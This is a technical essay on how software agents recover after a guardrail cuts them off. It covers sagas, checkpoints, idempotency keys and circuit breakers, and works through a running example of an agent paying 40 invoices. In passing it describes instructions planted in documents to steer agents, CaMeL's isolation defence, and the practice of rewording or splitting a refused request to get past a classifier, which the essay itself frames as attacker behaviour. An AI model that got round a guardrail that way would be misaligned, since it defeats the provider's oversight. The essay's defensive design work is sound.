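An agent that stops and waits for a person can continue later only if its program has recorded what it already did. Most recovery methods for agents draw on older database research about half-finished tasks. These methods save a task's state, reverse completed steps or keep a step from happening twice. Researchers have tested them mostly on crashes and tool errors, which often go away on a second try. Tests of two systems, Atomix and Cordon, have included something like a guardrail's block, but no published test appears to cover a response that a guardrail cut off partway.

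### Sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that runs for hours keeps everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which releases its locks when it finishes. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ that reverses its effect. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step finishes,

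T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the system reverses the finished steps, starting with the latest:

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

If a traveler needs five seats and the system can reserve only three, it cancels those three by subtracting them from the current number of reservations. Restoring the old number would erase bookings that other people made in the meantime.

The program can also save its state between steps. After a crash, the system reverses only the steps since the last save and continues from there. If it saves before every step, it can always go forward and needs no compensating actions. But Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that this works only if each step eventually succeeds when the system retries it often enough. That is a fair assumption when a step fails because a server is busy, but not when a guardrail justifiably refuses it, because the guardrail should refuse every retry too.

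In one of their examples, which resembles the accounts agent's 40 invoices, a bank calculates interest on all its accounts, and a failure on one account doesn't affect the others. The invoices are also independent, so each should be its own saga. If the developer treated the whole run as one saga, a stop at invoice 23 would make the program try to take back 23 payments that the company owed.

Some actions can't be fully undone. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and asking the bank to stop a mistaken check. A sent email is like the letter, since the company can correct it but can't erase what the supplier has read. A compensating action can also fail, and then somebody has to repair the task by hand, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call inelegant but practical.

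### Agents that reverse their steps

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to groups of agents. The system stores three kinds of information outside the model's conversation: the task's data, a log of each operation with the reasons for it, and the dependencies between operations. In the paper's travel example, every booking has a matching cancellation. If a flight booking fails, the system uses the recorded dependencies to determine which hotel and train bookings it has to cancel.

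The experiments used scheduling problems. In one, a family's Thanksgiving dinner plan is disrupted when the father's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7, working alone, made a new plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner past its deadline. SagaLLM goes back to the last saved state, cancels the affected parts of the schedule and replans them with all the original constraints. The example is useful evidence about keeping track of constraints, but changing a dinner plan is much easier than recovering a payment.

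*POLAR* (2026) notes that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the compensating actions. It also describes STRATUS, in which an undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them. In both designs, if a guardrail interrupted the task, the same classifier may also stop a model that has to read the offending text to plan the repair. Compensating actions that a programmer wrote in advance don't have this problem.

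### Holding back what can't be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be reversed. The agent can make a refundable hotel booking immediately, and Atomix cancels it if a later step fails. Atomix holds back emails and money transfers until every step in the group has succeeded. In the meantime, the agent gets a reply that the email is queued.

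To test this, the researchers ran 500 trials in which a workflow tried to send an email that it should have withheld. The reasons for withholding it included a failed tool, a timeout and a veto by a final check.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email mislabeled as reversible | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
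| Atomix | 0 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for each tool. The mislabeled row matters because a developer has to classify every tool correctly. Atomix had no clear advantage over checkpoints on ordinary faults. With a 30% chance of a fault on each tool call, Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, while restoring a checkpoint completed 16.

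The veto is the part of this experiment most like a guardrail, because a separate check rejects the work before anything leaves the system. A provider's classifier sends its refusal to the program, which would have to report it to Atomix as a failure.

In the invoice run, Atomix could have held the payment for invoice 23 until the model had finished the email, so the stop would have come before the money left. The supplier would have waited longer, but a person could have dealt with the invoice from the beginning. Atomix still has to release the payment and the email one after the other, so a failure between them could mean that only the first goes out. A developer can get much of the same benefit without Atomix by having the agent draft the email before it pays.

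*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar delay to file changes. The agent works on a temporary copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the whole chain of steps before releasing anything. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarize it and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could leak the key.

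The researchers wrote 45 tasks that end in a violation of their rules. An unprotected agent committed the violation in all 45. Defenses modeled on existing products stopped 14 violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because the same team designed the tasks and the rules, the perfect score shows that the mechanism works but is weak evidence of how many violations it would catch elsewhere. In a separate test, Cordon reversed bad steps in five prepared tasks, and all 15 checks confirmed that the work could resume. Cordon's tests resemble a guardrail stop more closely than the other tests do, but Cordon blocks complete actions and doesn't cut off a model's text.

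Cordon's rules for crashes would also suit a stopped agent. If a task has partly run and the records don't show how far it got, a person has to review it. If a message may already have gone out, Cordon doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed.

### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved record of a task's state from which it can resume. LangGraph, the framework that Zhou and colleagues used in their multi-agent tests, saves one after each step. LangChain, the company that makes it, explains that if several steps run in parallel and one fails, the results of the others are already safe and those steps don't have to run again. LangChain's *Durability* lists three settings for when to save:

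| Setting | When LangGraph saves | What a crash can lose |
|---|---|---|
| "sync" | Before the next step starts | The step in progress |
| "async" | While the next step runs | The step in progress and possibly the one before it |
| "exit" | When the run ends or pauses for a person | Everything since the run began |

The "exit" setting is the fastest, but a crash at invoice 23 would leave LangGraph with no record of any payment. An agent that moves money should use "sync".

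A hard stop causes a different problem, because the program keeps running and LangGraph saves as usual. Unless the developer's code checks the stop reason, the newest checkpoint may record the half-written email as the result of a finished step. That checkpoint also contains the offending invoice, so resuming from it could lead to repeated refusals.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, argue that a program shouldn't automatically restore its newest checkpoint. In their example, an agent saves an approved document, then saves an edit that fails a required check. When a tool then breaks, the newest checkpoint holds the rejected edit. Their small file-editing tests showed that a system can restore a rejected version, repair it later and end with a valid document, so the final result doesn't reveal the bad choice. They want the program to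 restore a version that still meets the task's conditions, and to decide separately whether it may take the next action or should stop.

Choosing an older checkpoint isn't enough to resume the invoice run safely. The last checkpoint without the offending text is from the end of invoice 22, before the agent paid invoice 23. An agent that resumes there will pay invoice 23 again. The program therefore has to store the record of payments separately from the conversation, so that it can discard the conversation and keep the record. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem similarly recommended storing money in transit in the database rather than in a running program's memory.

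*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a way to keep failed attempts out of an agent's memory. The agent analyzes data in short cycles and saves a cycle's results only if they pass a check. Otherwise it discards them and tries again, up to a limit. This would remove the unfinished email from the history but not the invoice, which the agent had read in an earlier, successful step. The paper tests the method on data analysis, where trying again is usually harmless.

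Frameworks also differ in what they repeat after a restart. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five of them handled crashes and pauses for human approval. LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after a pause, but it did after Khan killed the program. CrewAI repeated finished steps, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same approved action at once, all of them carried it out in 36 of 40 test settings. If two of the company's servers picked up the same interrupted run, both might pay the next supplier.

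### Repeating a step without acting twice

An idempotency key is an identifier that a program attaches to a request so that repeating the request has no further effect. If the accounts program sends a payment with the key "invoice-23-payment" and then sends it again, the payment service recognizes the key and doesn't pay twice. Ordinary code should build the key from the invoice number, because if the model generates a new key after each restart, the service will treat each request as a new payment.

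*UndoBench* (2026) tests what happens when a service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. Simply retrying duplicated the effect in 512 of 960 trials, always at services that could not recognize a repeated request. The rate of successful recovery rose from about 43% to 53% with idempotency keys, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These keys can only help if the receiving service supports them. For services that don't, LangChain's *durable execution* recommends checking for an existing result before repeating a step.

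An idempotency key makes a retry safe for the supplier's account, but the retry may still be inappropriate. The program also needs a limit on how often it retries.

### Circuit breakers and separate queues

A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. After a set number of failures, it blocks further calls for a while and then lets one through as a test. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) lists it among the patterns for agents as a way to avoid wasting tokens on a failing provider.

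It makes more sense for a circuit breaker to count the different documents that cause guardrail stops than to count errors or refusals. An ordinary breaker would miss many refusals if it counted only errors, and if it counted every refusal, repeated attempts on one bad invoice could block the 17 good ones after it. One refused invoice is a reason to set that invoice aside. Three different invoices refused in a row suggest a faulty update to the classifier or a batch of planted text, and either is a reason to pause the run. The faulty update that made Codex's reviewer block ordinary git pushes in July would have set off this kind of breaker quickly.

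Giving each worker its own guardrail queue would keep one stalled check from delaying other workers, but some capacity would sometimes sit idle. There appear to be no published tests of separate guardrail queues.

### Reading each document in a separate call

A developer can also arrange the work so that a stop interrupts less of it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This principle doesn't cover planted triggers, which cause harm by preventing an action. But keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, which is one way to follow the principle, also helps against stops.

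CaMeL is the best-known system of this kind. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and returns the values the program needs. CaMeL labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Instructions planted in the documents can make the second model return a wrong value, but they can't direct the first model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL defeats nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests, while performing about as well on the tasks. Those attacks try to steer the agent, so the result doesn't show how CaMeL would handle a guardrail stop.

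In the invoice run, a separate model call could read each invoice and return only the supplier's number, the order number, the amount and the due date. The testers' line items would then be in the input of one call instead of 72. If a guardrail stopped that call, it would do so before the payment, and the program would mark the invoice as unread and go on.

This adds one model call per invoice, raising the total from 161 to 201. The new calls are short because each contains a single invoice, and the main agent's history grows more slowly without the full text. The guardrail could mistakenly abort any of the 40 extra calls, but each mistake would lose only one invoice instead of the rest of the run.

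The benefit disappears if the reading model returns free text. A "description" field could copy the line items into the main history, so the fields should hold only numbers, dates and codes from a fixed list. The email to the supplier would then have to be plainer, but it can still confirm that payment is on its way without describing the testers' attacks. The reading model can still return a wrong amount, so the program should check the amount against the order and take the bank details from the company's own supplier list.

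### The invoice run, repaired

Suppose the company keeps its original design, in which one agent reads everything, but adds a ledger outside the conversation. The program writes a line before each payment or email and another when the confirmation arrives. When the classifier cuts off the email for invoice 23, the ledger contains:

| Invoices | Payment | Email |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | Confirmed | Sent |
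| 23 | Confirmed | Not sent |
| 24–40 | Not started | Not started |

The program finds the stop reason "refusal" and discards the half-written email. It moves invoice 23 to a quarantine folder that the agent can't open, and records the time and category of the refusal. It then looks up the key "invoice-23-payment" in the payment system and confirms that the supplier has the money. This check would matter even more if the program had stopped between sending the payment and recording the confirmation, because the ledger alone wouldn't show whether the payment had gone through.

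Next, the program starts a new conversation with the original instructions, the ledger and an order to begin at invoice 24. The new history keeps only the number and status from invoice 23, so no old text from that invoice can trigger the classifier. The agent needs 69 more calls, four for each of the remaining 17 invoices and one for the report.

Ordinary code fills in that report's figures, 40 payments made and 39 emails sent, from the ledger. The report states that the company has paid invoice 23 but hasn't told the supplier, because a guardrail stopped the email. It also gives the location of the quarantined invoice. The finance manager can read it and write to the supplier in a minute or two.

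If the ledger helps the manager discover that invoice 23 was fraudulent, the company can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse.

Telling an agent that something went wrong may not be enough for it to repair the damage. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models in 129 situations where an agent had already made an error, such as changing the wrong phone line. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from 16% of the errors it faced. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or where, hardly helped. A specific repair plan raised the best model's rate to 27%. In one of the simulated environments, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's test had left the error in place, and some of these still contained a duplicate payment. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors could not be fixed by any available action.

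These were the agents' own mistakes, which are harder to notice than a refusal with a stop reason, so agents might recover from guardrail stops more often. Still, the results are a good reason to have ordinary code keep the ledger and check the payments, and to give the model a specific instruction such as "begin at invoice 24".

### Resume, skip, escalate or end

The right response to a guardrail stop depends on whether the agent's last action can be undone and whether the guardrail may have been right. The rules below combine Atomix's classes of action with Zhang and Liu's point that stopping can be correct. Nobody appears to have tested such rules on real guardrail stops.

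| What the agent had done | The stop is probably a false positive | The stop may be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the document | Skip the document and resume | Quarantine the document and resume with unrelated items |
| Made a reversible change | Keep the change and resume from the next step | Pause this item and let a person decide whether to reverse the change |
| Made an irreversible change | Record it, don't repeat it, and resume with the next item | Ask a person at once and hold similar actions until they answer |
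| Possibly made a change | Check the outside system and resume only after a clear answer | End the run and ask a person |

The program should judge the stop by the company's own records, because an attacker can write anything in a document. The firm that sent invoice 23 is on the supplier list, the invoice matches an order, and the refusal's category, "cyber", fits what the firm sells. The stop is probably a false positive, so the agent can go on to invoice 24. If an invoice instead comes from an unknown sender, matches no order and contains a passage about biological weapons, the classifier may have reacted to planted text. The invoice may also be fraudulent, so a person should look at it before the agent pays any other new payee.

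Even when a refusal is probably a false positive, the program shouldn't keep trying until something works. A program that rewords a refused request, splits it into pieces or sends it to one model after another is doing what an attacker would do, and could lead a provider such as OpenAI to cut off the company's access. It is reasonable to try once more with a fallback model that the provider permits or the company has approved for this purpose. If that fails too, the document should go to a person.

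Removing invoice 23 from the history doesn't bypass the guardrail, because the program no longer has the model process that invoice and the other invoices don't depend on it. If the refused document is the whole task, such as a single contract the agent was supposed to summarize, there is nothing left to resume, so the program should end the run and report that it has no summary.
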